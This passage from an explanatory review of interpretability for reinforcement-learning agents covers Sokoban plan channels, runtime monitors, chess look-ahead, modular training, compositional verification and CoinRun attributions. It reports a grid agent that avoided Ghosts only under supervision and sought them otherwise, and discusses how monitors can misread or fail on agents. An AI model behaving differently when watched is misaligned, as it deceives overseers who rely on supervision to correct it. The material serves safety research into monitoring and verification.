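| Box movement | 20 | where the agent will push a box in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | where the agent will walk in one direction | 53.2% |
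| Combined path | 29 | movement in two or more directions | |
| Next action, on the grid | 4 | the next move, at the agent's own square | 98.9% |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | the next move, on every square | 99.7% |
| Entities | 8 | targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | |
| No label | 21 | no pattern found | |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the *path channels*. To test whether they store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels carried over from earlier steps, so that they could react only to the latest picture of the board. This reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased the memory of 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced it by 41.3%. The plan therefore depends much more on the memory of the path channels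 than on that of the other channels.

The channels' advantage over the probes is smaller than the labels suggest. The new scores count an edit as successful if any alternative action works, so the fair comparison is with the probes' best-case scores. For box movement, the channels score 86.3% and the probes 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error. The channels do much better for the agent's own path, at 53.2% against 20.7%, and their score includes moments when the agent was pushing a box, when its own path channels matter less. The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are unsurprising, because the pooled ones feed the final block that picks the move.

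The larger advantage is that once researchers know which channels represent the plan, they can examine the weights of the filters connecting those channels to see how one part of the plan affects another. A probe learns to use whatever predicts the plan, so the earlier probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with it.

### How the network builds a plan

The first filters respond to boxes, targets and the agent by adding small amounts of activity next to them in the path channels, which gives the plan its starting points. A second set of filters, the *plan extension kernels*, lengthens these fragments. In the "box right" channel, one kernel copies activity one square to the right, extending a path forward from a box, and another copies it to the left, extending a path backward from a target. Other kernels copy activity between the channels for different directions, so a path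 can turn. These are weaker than the kernels that extend a path in a straight line, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

Each pass through a layer moves the activity by one square. This partly explains why so many channels do similar work, since copies in different layers let a path grow several squares in one time step. Another reason is that some box channels mainly hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while others hold moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If the agent has to push one box right across a square and later push another box down across it, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over.

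Paths stop at walls, boxes and targets because other filters put negative activity there. This activity also lets the network abandon a dead end. In one level, a path growing backward from the target went straight through a junction, turned once and hit a wall. The extension kernels carried the wall's negative activity back along the path, weakening the path as far as the junction, where the other branch could then grow. When the researchers forced the activity near the wall to be positive, the network drew its plan straight through the wall. They ran similar tests on positions from 512 levels where part of a plan was fading next to a negative square. Removing the negative value kept the plan alive in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They suggest that the short-term channels also use negative values to choose between routes, which this test didn't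 separate out.

### One box with two equally good routes

The choice between routes is easiest to see when a single box has to move both down and right to reach its target, and going down first takes as many moves as going right first. By the second tick, fragments of both routes are visible, growing from the box and from the target, and the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active on the box's square.

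The two channels then compete. Each short-term channel strengthens itself and weakens the channels for other directions on the same square, which the researchers call a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it can turn a small lead into a decision. Let $d$ and $r$ be the activity for "down" and "right", and suppose that each tick changes them to

$$d' = 1.3\,d - 0.5\,r \qquad r' = 1.3\,r - 0.5\,d$$

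Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between $d$ and $r$ grows by a factor of 1.8 per tick. If $d$ starts at 0.52 and $r$ at 0.48, they are 0.44 and 0.36 after one tick and 0.37 and 0.14 after three. After four, $d$ is 0.41 and $r$ is just below zero, so "down" no longer has a competitor. In the real network, additional functions keep the winning value from growing without limit.

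In the actual level, the tie breaks in favor of "down" during the second time step because its channel reinforces itself slightly more than the "right" channel does. The extension kernels then spread the result along the rest of the route. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the connections between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so the network does rely on these connections to choose between them.

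The network then has to turn the plan into a move. The agent-movement channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes, and add a path for the agent to reach that position. The next-action channels pick out the part of this path at the agent's current square and spread it across the whole board, where the final block reads it. After the move, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

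The network usually takes the shorter route, seemingly because that route connects first and not because the network measures length. If so, it should take a longer route when that one connects first, which its behaviour alone wouldn't suggest. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7. When both routes were missing two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one.

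### Do the other networks work the same way?

A network trained from different random weights might have learned a different method. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks from separate runs, using an automatic procedure that labels channels that predict some future movement well enough. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels, and most clearly showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The procedure found 28 to 36 movement channels per network. On the first network, its labels agreed only moderately with the hand-made ones. For this replication, they compared labels and weights rather than repeating the ablations, which would have given stronger evidence.

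They also used this explanation to fix a failure. The original network solved a maze-like level on a 20-by-20 grid but failed on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions because the activity faded after 10 to 15 squares. If each square passed on 90% of the activity it received, about 21% would be left after 15 squares and only 1.5% after 40. Making the kernels 1.2 times as strong would raise the share passed on to 108%, so the signal would no longer fade.

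Multiplying the kernels that update the memory by a constant got the network through the 40-by-40 level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but the detailed account gives 1.2 and reports that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere became chaotic, so 1.2 is better supported. The same change raised the largest zigzag level the network could solve from 15-by-15 to 25-by-25. For boards of these sizes, the researchers also had to replace the final block, which only accepts 10-by-10 boards, with a small probe that picks the same action about 78% of the time. The repair shows that they had found the cause of the fading, but it did not produce a network that handles boards of any size.

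### What the account leaves out

Labels cover 75 of the 96 channels, or 78%, but this doesn't measure how much of the agent's behaviour can be explained. A label such as "box right" describes its channel only roughly. The researchers predicted each channel's activity from the contents of the board and the agent's future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 66% for box channels and 51% for agent channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because the prediction was linear and left out routes that the network evaluated and then discarded.

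The 21 unlabelled channels belong to a group whose memory seems to matter little, since erasing it reduced performance by 10.5%. The test removed only that memory, so the channels may still contribute to how the agent reacts to the current board. The account also mostly ignores a second memory in each layer, the *cell state*. Replacing the cell state carried into each step with its average value reduced performance by about 21%. The researchers left it out because the agent doesn't need it on most levels, but a safety engineer would want to know on which levels it does.

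Two kinds of behaviour remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first. This saves walking, but nobody knows what determines when it switches. Small changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving the agent's starting position by one square, also sometimes change which plan it follows. The second gap is more worrying for safety because two nearly identical situations can lead to different plans for reasons the account doesn't cover.

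There is also disagreement about whether the network evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan, failed to find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search by comparing plans. The 2025 paper treats the strength of a path's activity as something like a value, and on that basis describes the network as a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for a stored plan is much stronger than for this description. Path strength helps decide between routes, but it doesn't track the reward's penalty of 0.1 points per step.

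### Reading the plan while the agent runs

A readable plan could be useful to a *runtime monitor*, a separate program that observes an agent and can stop it. Suppose a similar agent moved crates in a warehouse where one square had to stay clear as a fire exit. The monitor could read the box channels at that square and its neighbours and raise an alarm while a crate headed there was still many moves away. A monitor that observes only actions would detect the problem only at the last push, which may be irreversible in an environment like Sokoban.

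The reading is least reliable at the start of an episode. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each episode out of their probe tests because the plan was still forming. But serious mistakes can happen early. In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too soon when it didn't have that time.

The agent partly compensates for this by walking in small circles before it touches a box. During these circles its plan improves faster than at comparable moments, and making the agent wait six steps at the start removes about three quarters of the early circles. Waiting also increases the share of levels solved by 4.7%. A monitor could therefore hold the agent still until its plan stops changing, then check the plan.

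False alarms are another difficulty. If the monitor wrongly reported a plan to block the exit in one episode out of 100, and the agent really had such a plan in one out of 10,000, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real plan. Blocking a bad plan once may not be enough. When researchers stopped interfering with the Sokoban agent's plan, it usually went back to a plan of its own. That helped when the researchers had imposed a poor plan, but an agent with a dangerous plan might also return to it.

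### Does this work for larger networks?

Most agents people would want to monitor are much larger than the Sokoban network. Researchers have applied similar methods to the networks below, but only the first learned its task directly by reinforcement learning.

| Network | Task | Weights | How it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Sokoban | 1.29 million | reinforcement learning |
| Leela's policy network | chess | 109 million | supervised learning from an earlier network's search |
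| π0-FAST | real robot arm | 3 billion | imitation of recorded robot movements |
| OpenVLA | simulated robot arm | 7 billion | imitation of recorded robot movements |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | using websites | about 7 billion | text prediction, then fine-tuning that included reinforcement learning |

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess program that, like KataGo, combines a neural network with search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. This network was trained to predict the search results of earlier versions, which had learned through self-play. It is a transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so researchers can test squares one at a time.

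The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. For each one, they made a slightly altered position with a different best move. They then ran the network on the original position, replacing one square's activations with those from the altered position. The effect was unusually large for the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. In the tenth layer, it could lower the probability of the right first move from, for example, 50% to 13%. A probe could also identify that square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

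Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to positions up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers several lines of play, although this varied greatly with the position. These results establish that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions but don't describe how, a limit that Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. The Sokoban account goes further because it traces the plan through the weights to the action.

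That last part matters a lot for a monitor, as later work on the same chess network shows. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer into the move the network would output if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead still worked normally, and the network's own value head rated the right move above the chosen one 97% of the time. The last layers had replaced the right move, usually with a quieter one. Most of the right moves began a sacrifice, and the late layers favour cautious play.

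To test this explanation, they shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. A monitor that read the middle layers would therefore have reported a move that the network wasn't going to play. Here the override made the network too cautious, but the method doesn't guarantee that an override will err toward caution.

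Interpretability work on robots has so far produced more ways to steer models than explanations of them. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, identified the words each neuron makes more likely and grouped neurons by themes such as "slow" or "up". They then held a group's activations at a fixed value while the model ran. In simulation, fixing the "fast" groups produced movements 28% larger on average than fixing the "slow" groups.

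On a real arm, the "low" group lowered the path along which the robot carried a toy, and the "slow" group reduced its speed. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out the unsteered model's movements while the researchers recorded what the steered versions would have done at each moment. Like the replayed van trip, the test therefore measured only the direct effect on each decision. Häon and colleagues warn that a group's meaning can drift between models and tasks, and that a "slow" group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

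The least encouraging evidence comes from an agent built on a language model. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tasks on live websites, along with a list of the actions each page allowed. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist. A probe could partly predict these invented actions before the model wrote anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, the probe ranked them correctly 80% of the time.

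Steering with a similar probe, which read the model just as it began to name the page element, corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. That would be useful, but it doesn't explain why the model invents actions. When Aghzal and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible, their best combination of changes to individual components fixed only 8.9% of the errors. The model also relied on different information at different steps. In about half of the valid steps, it had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history, even when the researchers scrambled the list.

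The probe was also fragile. Reformatting the list of actions without changing the actions made both the prediction and the steering much worse. A monitor that relied on this probe could stop working after a routine change to the software around the model, even if the model hadn't changed.

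## Can a policy network be trained to separate into understandable modules?

Researchers labelled the Sokoban network's channels by hand, but nobody could do this for a network with millions of neurons. Another approach is to train the network to divide into a few *modules*, each a group of neurons that are strongly connected to each other and carry out one identifiable function. Small policy networks can learn to divide this way, usually with some loss of performance. It is much harder to show that the modules are independent enough to check separately.

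### Why modules?

If a van's policy had one module for steering and one for braking, an engineer would have two parts to explain instead of thousands. They could disable the braking module, see whether anything other than braking changed, and then do the same with steering. Modules also avoid the problem that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. With only a few modules, the engineer could also test every on-off combination, since three modules have only eight.

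A network is *structurally* modular if its connections are strong within groups of neurons and weak between them, and *functionally* modular if each group does its own job more or less independently. Engineers can measure structural modularity from the weights alone, but explaining the network module by module requires functional modularity.

Ordinary training produces a little modular structure. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) divided the neurons of trained image classifiers into groups and measured the strength of the connections between groups. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and measured again. Large classifiers divided more cleanly than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies.

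However, that is only a comparison with chance. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues split a layer of an image classifier into two groups and found about 60% of the squared weight inside the groups, where a random split would give 50%.

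### A penalty on long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) proposed brain-inspired modular training in *Seeing is Believing*. Long connections in a brain use energy and take up space, so neurons that work together tend to be close together. Artificial neurons have no location, so Liu and colleagues gave each one a position and added a term to the training objective that penalizes long connections. Soligo and colleagues adapted this method to reinforcement learning.

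In their version, each layer is a row of neurons with horizontal positions between 0 and 1, and neighbouring rows are one unit apart. The *connection cost* is

$$L_{cc}=\lambda\sum_{i,j}\log\big((d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big)\qquad d_{ij}=\sqrt{(x_j-x_i)^2+(y_j-y_i)^2}$$

The sum covers every pair of neurons in adjacent layers. The weight between them is $w_{ij}$ and the length of the connection is $d_{ij}$. The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty, and $d_s$, which was 0.95 in the main experiments, controls how much length matters. (The paper prints $y_i + y_j$ in the distance, but the range of distances it gives, 1 to $\sqrt2$, requires a difference.)

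For a weight of 1, the penalty is $\log(1.05) \approx 0.05$ on a connection straight to the next row and $\log(1.46) \approx 0.38$, almost eight times as much, on one across the full width. The logarithm also makes the penalty lower for a few strong connections than for many weak ones. Two full-width connections with weights of 1 have a total penalty of 0.76, while a single one with a weight of 2 has a penalty of 0.66. A plain penalty on the size of the weights would be the same in both cases.

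Two neurons that need to be connected may start far apart, so the method also moves neurons. At regular intervals, it picks the ten neurons in each layer with the largest total weight, tries swapping each with every other neuron in its layer, and keeps the swap that reduces the penalty most. A neuron keeps all its connections when it moves, so the network still computes the same thing. The penalty starts only after 20% of training, when the network has already learned something useful, and moving neurons shortens important connections so that the network can keep them.

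The penalty rises to full strength within the first 30% of training. Later, the researchers delete barely connected neurons and any weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer. They then finish training without the penalty.

### Measuring and finding modules

A module's *isolation* is the share of its connection strength that stays inside it:

$$I(C)=\frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}}+W_{\text{ext}}}$$

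$W_{\text{int}}$ is the sum of the absolute weights between neurons in module $C$, and $W_{\text{ext}}$ is the same sum for connections that enter or leave $C$. A network's score is the average over its modules, or zero if it has only one.

Suppose the van's steering module has internal weights of 2, −1.5 and 0.5, and its braking module has 1, −0.6 and 0.4. Two connections run between them, with weights of −0.3 and 0.2. Without the signs, the totals are 4 for steering, 2 for braking and 0.5 in between:

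$$I(\text{steering})=\frac{4}{4.5}\approx0.89\qquad I(\text{braking})=\frac{2}{2.5}=0.80$$

The network scores about 0.84. For comparison, if every neuron connected equally to every neuron in the next layer, cutting the network down the middle would give each half a score of 1/3.

The modules still have to be found. The *Louvain algorithm*, a standard tool for finding communities in networks, looks for the division with the highest *modularity*:

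$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between two neurons, $k_i$ is the total strength of neuron $i$'s connections, $m$ is the total for the network, and $\delta$ is 1 if both neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The fraction $k_ik_j/2m$ is the strength expected by chance, so $Q$ is high when neurons in the same group are connected more strongly than that. The algorithm repeatedly moves neurons between groups and merges groups to raise $Q$.

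This works badly on neural networks. The formula calculates the connections expected by chance as if any two neurons could connect, but a real network only connects adjacent layers, so the algorithm tends to cut a long module into pieces. It also tends to group an input with everything it feeds into, even when those neurons belong to different modules.

Soligo and colleagues first divide the network into groups by its weights, leaving out the inputs, and later add each input to the group it is most strongly connected to. They also divide the neurons a second time, by which activations rise and fall together over 10,000 episodes. Then they merge neighbouring groups from the weight-based division, each time choosing the merger that most increases the sum of the isolation score and the agreement between the two divisions. They stop when no merger increases this sum. Averaged over the penalty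 strengths they tested, this raised isolation from 0.72 to 0.92 and agreement from 0.31 to 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Some of the gain in isolation is automatic, because merging two groups turns the connections between them into internal ones.

Correlations also call for some caution, since neurons can be active together without working together. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) describes a group in a language model that was found from its joint activity and passed a statistical check, but removing it improved the model's predictions. A group therefore needs an intervention test before it can be called a functional module.

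### Modules for each direction of movement

Soligo and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the first, the agent must reach a goal on a 4-by-4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The second is a three-dimensional version of this task on a 3-by-3-by-2 grid. In the third, the agent must go to the correct one of two keys. The networks receive each object's coordinates relative to the agent, so they don't have to learn to locate objects from images. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the agent succeeds, collides with an obstacle, reaches the wrong key or has taken 100 steps.

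As the penalty increased, the networks split into one module per axis of movement. The layers nearest the output separated first, and the inputs and outputs moved so that the horizontal coordinates lined up with the actions "left" and "right". This happened consistently across networks with different random starting weights. In the key task, both modules still used the input that identifies the correct key, which both need.

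The researchers tested the modules in three example networks by disabling them one at a time, setting all of each module's parameters to −50. The table compares behaviour over 10,000 episodes.

| Network | Module disabled | Share of actions on that axis, before → after | Reduction | Success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles | forward/backward | 36.1% → 6.3% | 82% | 77% → 40% |
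| 3D obstacles | left/right | 42.6% → 6.2% | 85% | 77% → 45% |
| 3D obstacles | up/down | 21.3% → 6.0% | 72% | 77% → 53% |
| Keys, strong penalty | up/down | 51.0% → 2.4% | 95% | 94% → 35% |
| Keys, strong penalty | left/right | 49.0% → 3.0% | 94% | 94% → 39% |
| Keys, weak penalty | up/down | 50.1% → 4.8% | 90% | 99% → 40% |
| Keys, weak penalty | left/right | 49.9% → 28.0% | 44% | 99% → 16% |

The reductions here come from the published action counts. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for three rows: 83% for forward/backward, and 91% and 42% for the weakly penalised network. On both sets of figures, the division is clear under a strong penalty but only partial under a weak one.

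However, the test provides more evidence about the network's connections than about what the modules compute. If the parameters leading to "up" and "down" are all −50, the network will seldom choose those actions, whatever the module computed before. Soligo and colleagues call this a preliminary demonstration and suggest that changing activations may be more informative than changing weights.

They also reversed the signs of a module's parameters, which makes the agent act wrongly instead of leaving out an action. In the strongly penalised key network, up or down moves that ended in success originally outnumbered those that ended in failure by 37 to 1. The ratio was 9 to 1 with the up/down module disabled and 1 to 103 with its signs reversed. The last ratio is imprecise because it depends on a rounded success rate of 0.01% per move. Most failures with reversed signs also seem to be time-outs,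 since the failure rate was 1.03% per move and an agent that wanders until the 100-step limit fails once per 100 moves.

### Is an agent with a disabled module still safe?

Soligo and colleagues point out that disabling a module in the obstacle tasks didn't increase the share of actions that ended in failure, and conclude that the remaining modules could still make decisions. For safety, failures per episode matter more. When they disabled the forward/backward module, failures per action fell from about 9% to about 2%, but the action counts imply that the average episode lengthened from 2.6 steps to about 25 and that the share of episodes ending in failure rose from 23% to 60%. A time-out takes 100 steps, so with an average of 25, at most a quarter of the episodes timed out. Collisions therefore ended at least 35% of episodes, compared with at most 23% before.

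The intact network was hardly safe either, and the penalty may be part of the reason. At the point where modules emerged, the average return was 11.4% lower than without the penalty in the 2D obstacle task, 12.5% lower in the 3D obstacle task and only 0.8% lower in the key task. As the penalty increased, the networks in the obstacle tasks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, until they ignored the obstacles.

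A likely explanation is geometric. An obstacle one square to the right blocks a move to the right, but an obstacle one square to the right and one up doesn't. A left/right module that receives only horizontal coordinates can't tell these apart, so avoiding obstacles properly requires connections that carry information between the axes, and the penalty discourages these. In this case, the most readable network is readable partly because it drops the information that matters most for safety.

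The increase in training time, 17% on average, is easier to accept. When modules emerged, the networks had 90.5% fewer parameters in the 2D task, 96.5% fewer in the 3D task and 89% fewer in the key task. With so few connections, it is easier to see which inputs a policy relies on. The next section describes a flaw that the same method revealed in a policy for the video game Pong.

### Separate wiring without separate functions

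Navigation on a grid divides naturally into axes, but most tasks don't divide so neatly. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It formed three parallel modules, visible in a diagram of its connections, and answered every question correctly. Removing any one module cut accuracy to between 15% and 34%. The researchers compare this to voting, but a majority vote among three reliable modules would survive the loss of one. It seems more likely that each module supplies part of the evidence, so none has a subtask of its own that an engineer could check.

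In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Béna and Goodman tested how sparse the connections between two groups of neurons must be before the groups specialise in different functions. They connected two groups of 100 neurons and showed each group a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each group only needed to send the other one bit, indicating whether its own digit was odd or even. Even so, on two of their three measures, the groups began to specialise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them remained. On the third, specialisation rose substantially only below about 11%. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), a later version of the work, adds that specialisation appears only if the features of the environment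 are separable.

Golechha and colleagues trained networks with a reward for keeping weights inside groups. This made every part of a small network for modular addition completely separable without reducing its accuracy. Yet across their image and language tasks, the groups were no more specialised than those in ordinary networks. Circuits did become smaller, at least in an image classifier, which makes them easier to search for. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a similar result for another penalty based on position, which made circuits more concentrated but single neurons no easier to label.

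Other methods train for separate functions more directly. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* penalises two groups of neurons for carrying the same information. On a task with two independent memories, networks divided the work between the groups only when trained with this penalty. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes modules compete to handle each input. The modules came to specialise in different classes of images, but according to the paper, this isn't enough to claim modular computation throughout the network.

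### Choosing the modules in advance

Unlike all these methods, *gradient routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose what each module does. It blocks some of the updates during training so that chosen examples can change only chosen parts of the network.

They tested this on an agent in a 5-by-5 grid with two kinds of target, Diamond, which it should reach, and Ghost, which it should avoid. The supervisor could check which target the agent had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under supervision. An agent trained on rewards alone learned to avoid Ghosts under supervision and to seek out nearby ones otherwise.

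The gradient-routed network had two experts and a gate that mixed their outputs. When a supervised episode ended at a Diamond, training updated only the Diamond expert and taught the gate to use it. Supervised episodes that ended at a Ghost did the same for the Ghost expert. Unsupervised episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers used only the Diamond expert. With 5% supervision, it did about as well as the alternatives with six times as much supervision.

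Cloud and colleagues suggest that this works because of *absorption*. Once an expert has learned to reach Ghosts from a few supervised examples, it also becomes active in similar unsupervised episodes, so the rest of the network is under less training pressure to learn the same skill. They describe the setting as simplistic and note that the method requires the policy to still behave coherently after the removal, which it will not always do.

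Results with language models also suggest that putting a skill in one place doesn't guarantee that it can be removed cleanly. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to confine memorised text to particular neurons. The model's general performance got worse even before any neurons were removed, and as training went on, the model depended increasingly on the neurons that were supposed to be removable.

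Newer methods address this by disabling the removable part of the network for part of training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) sets the removable weights to zero while training the model on ordinary text, and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) switches off the removable experts whenever the model trains on general data. The MiniGrid networks were never trained with a module missing, which may help explain why their success rates fell so much.

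### Can engineers verify modules separately?

Soligo and colleagues suggest that relatively independent modules could be formally verified in isolation, which would make the proofs simpler. Deciding whether an input can ever affect an action's score is, in general, one of the coNP-complete questions discussed earlier, but it is easy when no path of connections leads from the input to the score, because the input then can't affect it. If a network has dropped its obstacle inputs, an engineer could prove in seconds that it ignores obstacles, and refuse to deploy it.

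A high isolation score doesn't rule out one module changing another's decision if some connections between them remain. Suppose that at a bend, the van's steering module gives "turn left" a score of 2.0 and "straight on" a score of 1.2. A connection from the braking module adds 0.05 times its activation to the score for "straight on". A weight that small hardly changes the isolation score, but if the activation goes above 16, the connection adds more than 0.8 and the van drives straight on.

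*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is the standard way to handle such connections. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the simplest rule, for two components $M_1$ and $M_2$:

$$M_1 \models A\rightarrow P \quad\text{and}\quad M_2\models A\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{the combined system satisfies } P$$

Here $P$ could be "the van turns at this bend" and $A$ "the braking signal stays below 16". The engineer has to prove that steering works for every braking signal below 16, and that the braking module never sends a signal of 16 or more. Both proofs must cover every input in the operating domain, and every connection between the modules needs a similar limit. Test drives in which the signal stayed below 16 would not prove that it always does.

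*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* applies this idea to networks cut into successive blocks of layers. In its worked example, the verifier first proves that the two numbers passed between the blocks stay within ±5 and ±10, but these limits are too loose to prove the required property of the output. Sampled inputs suggest limits of ±2 and ±4, but other inputs may exceed them. The method tries values in between and arrives at ±4 and ±7, which it can prove for the earlier block and which are tight enough to prove the output property for the later one. In tests on seven networks, it verified nearly seven times as many properties as the leading tools. The blocks don't need to have understandable functions for this to work. Separate verification depends on proven limits at the connections, so understandable modules are useful mainly if they leave fewer connections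 to limit.

Even modules with no connections between them can form an unsafe policy, because they control the same van. Suppose its tyres can provide a total acceleration of 8 m/s² before they slide. The braking module never demands more than 6, and neither does the steering module, so each is safe by itself. If the van brakes and swerves at the same moment, the two demands act at right angles:

$$\sqrt{6^2+6^2}\approx 8.5 > 8$$

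The van skids even though both modules satisfy their specifications and their isolation is a perfect 1, because the specifications leave out the grip they share. A test that disables one module at a time would also miss the problem, since the skid happens only when both are active. *MinShap* (2026) lists other ways parts of a network can fail to act independently in such tests, including redundancy, where one part compensates for the loss of another.

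The remedy is to start with the safety of the whole system and work out what each part must guarantee. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for a network inside a physical machine from the machine's safety property, so that one tool can verify the network and another can check the reasoning about the physics. For the van, limiting each module to 5.6 m/s² would keep the total acceleration below 8 m/s² but weaken braking on a straight road. To allow full braking whenever the wheels are straight, the braking module would need information about the steering module's output, which means adding back a connection that the training penalty discourages.

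## Can looking inside an agent reveal faults before deployment?

An engineer who examines the van's network hopes to find faults that test drives haven't exposed. This has worked only some of the time in small game-playing agents. Researchers who studied an agent for the platform game CoinRun in detail explained many of its mistakes but missed the largest one. In Pong, one of the field's most familiar test games, a human-readable policy exposed a fault nobody had known about.

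### Reading a CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level from left to right, avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava, to collect a coin at the far end. The game generates each level at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. In 2020, five researchers trained a convolutional network on the game for about two billion steps and studied what it had learned. The network receives one small colour image at a time and has no memory. It outputs a value estimate and a probability for each action. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the value estimate is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level, with a small discount for time.

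Their main tool was *attribution*, which divides one of the network's outputs among the activations in an earlier layer. The simplest method multiplies each activation by the output's sensitivity to small changes in that activation, but this fails when the effect has levelled off. Suppose the value estimate is 0.5 with no coin in view and rises by 0.1 for each unit of activation in a coin channel, up to a maximum of 0.9. At an activation of 10, a small change doesn't affect the estimate, so the method attributes none of the estimate to the coin, although the coin raised it by 0.4.

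The researchers used *integrated gradients*, which raises all the activations gradually from zero to their actual levels and adds up the sensitivity along the way:

$$\text{attribution}_i=a_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

Here $a_i$ is one activation, $F$ computes the value estimate from the layer's activations $a$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from zero to $a$. In the example, the sensitivity is 0.1 for the first 40% of the way and zero after that, so it averages 0.04 and the coin's attribution is $10\times0.04=0.4$, as it should be. The attributions for a whole layer always add up to $F(a)-F(0)$.

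They applied this to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, and used a statistical method to combine the channels into a handful of features. Most of these features closely matched a single channel. The researchers labelled each feature by looking at the parts of game images that activated it most, and found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others. Such features were much harder to find in the other layers. The researchers then drew the attributions in colour over a recording of the game to show which objects were raising the value estimate and which were lowering it.

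The agent failed fewer than 1% of levels, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it had no information about the hidden buzzsaw. It drifted too far to the right, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late to avoid. In another case, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often failures can be explained this way.

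They also searched for moments when the value estimate did not match what happened next. In one case, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the network mistook it for a coin. The estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. In another, the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so they would not have shown up in a record of wins and losses. Finding them is useful to a safety engineer because an error that does no harm in one level could occur at a more dangerous moment in another.

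### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To test their labels, the researchers edited the network. A feature corresponds to a direction $v$ in the space of the layer's channels, and the edit removes that direction from the activations before the next layer receives them:

$$a'=a-\frac{a\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

If the feature is a single channel, removing it just means setting that channel to zero. They removed the buzzsaw feature from one copy of the network and the feature for left-moving enemies from another. The table gives the share of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

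| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
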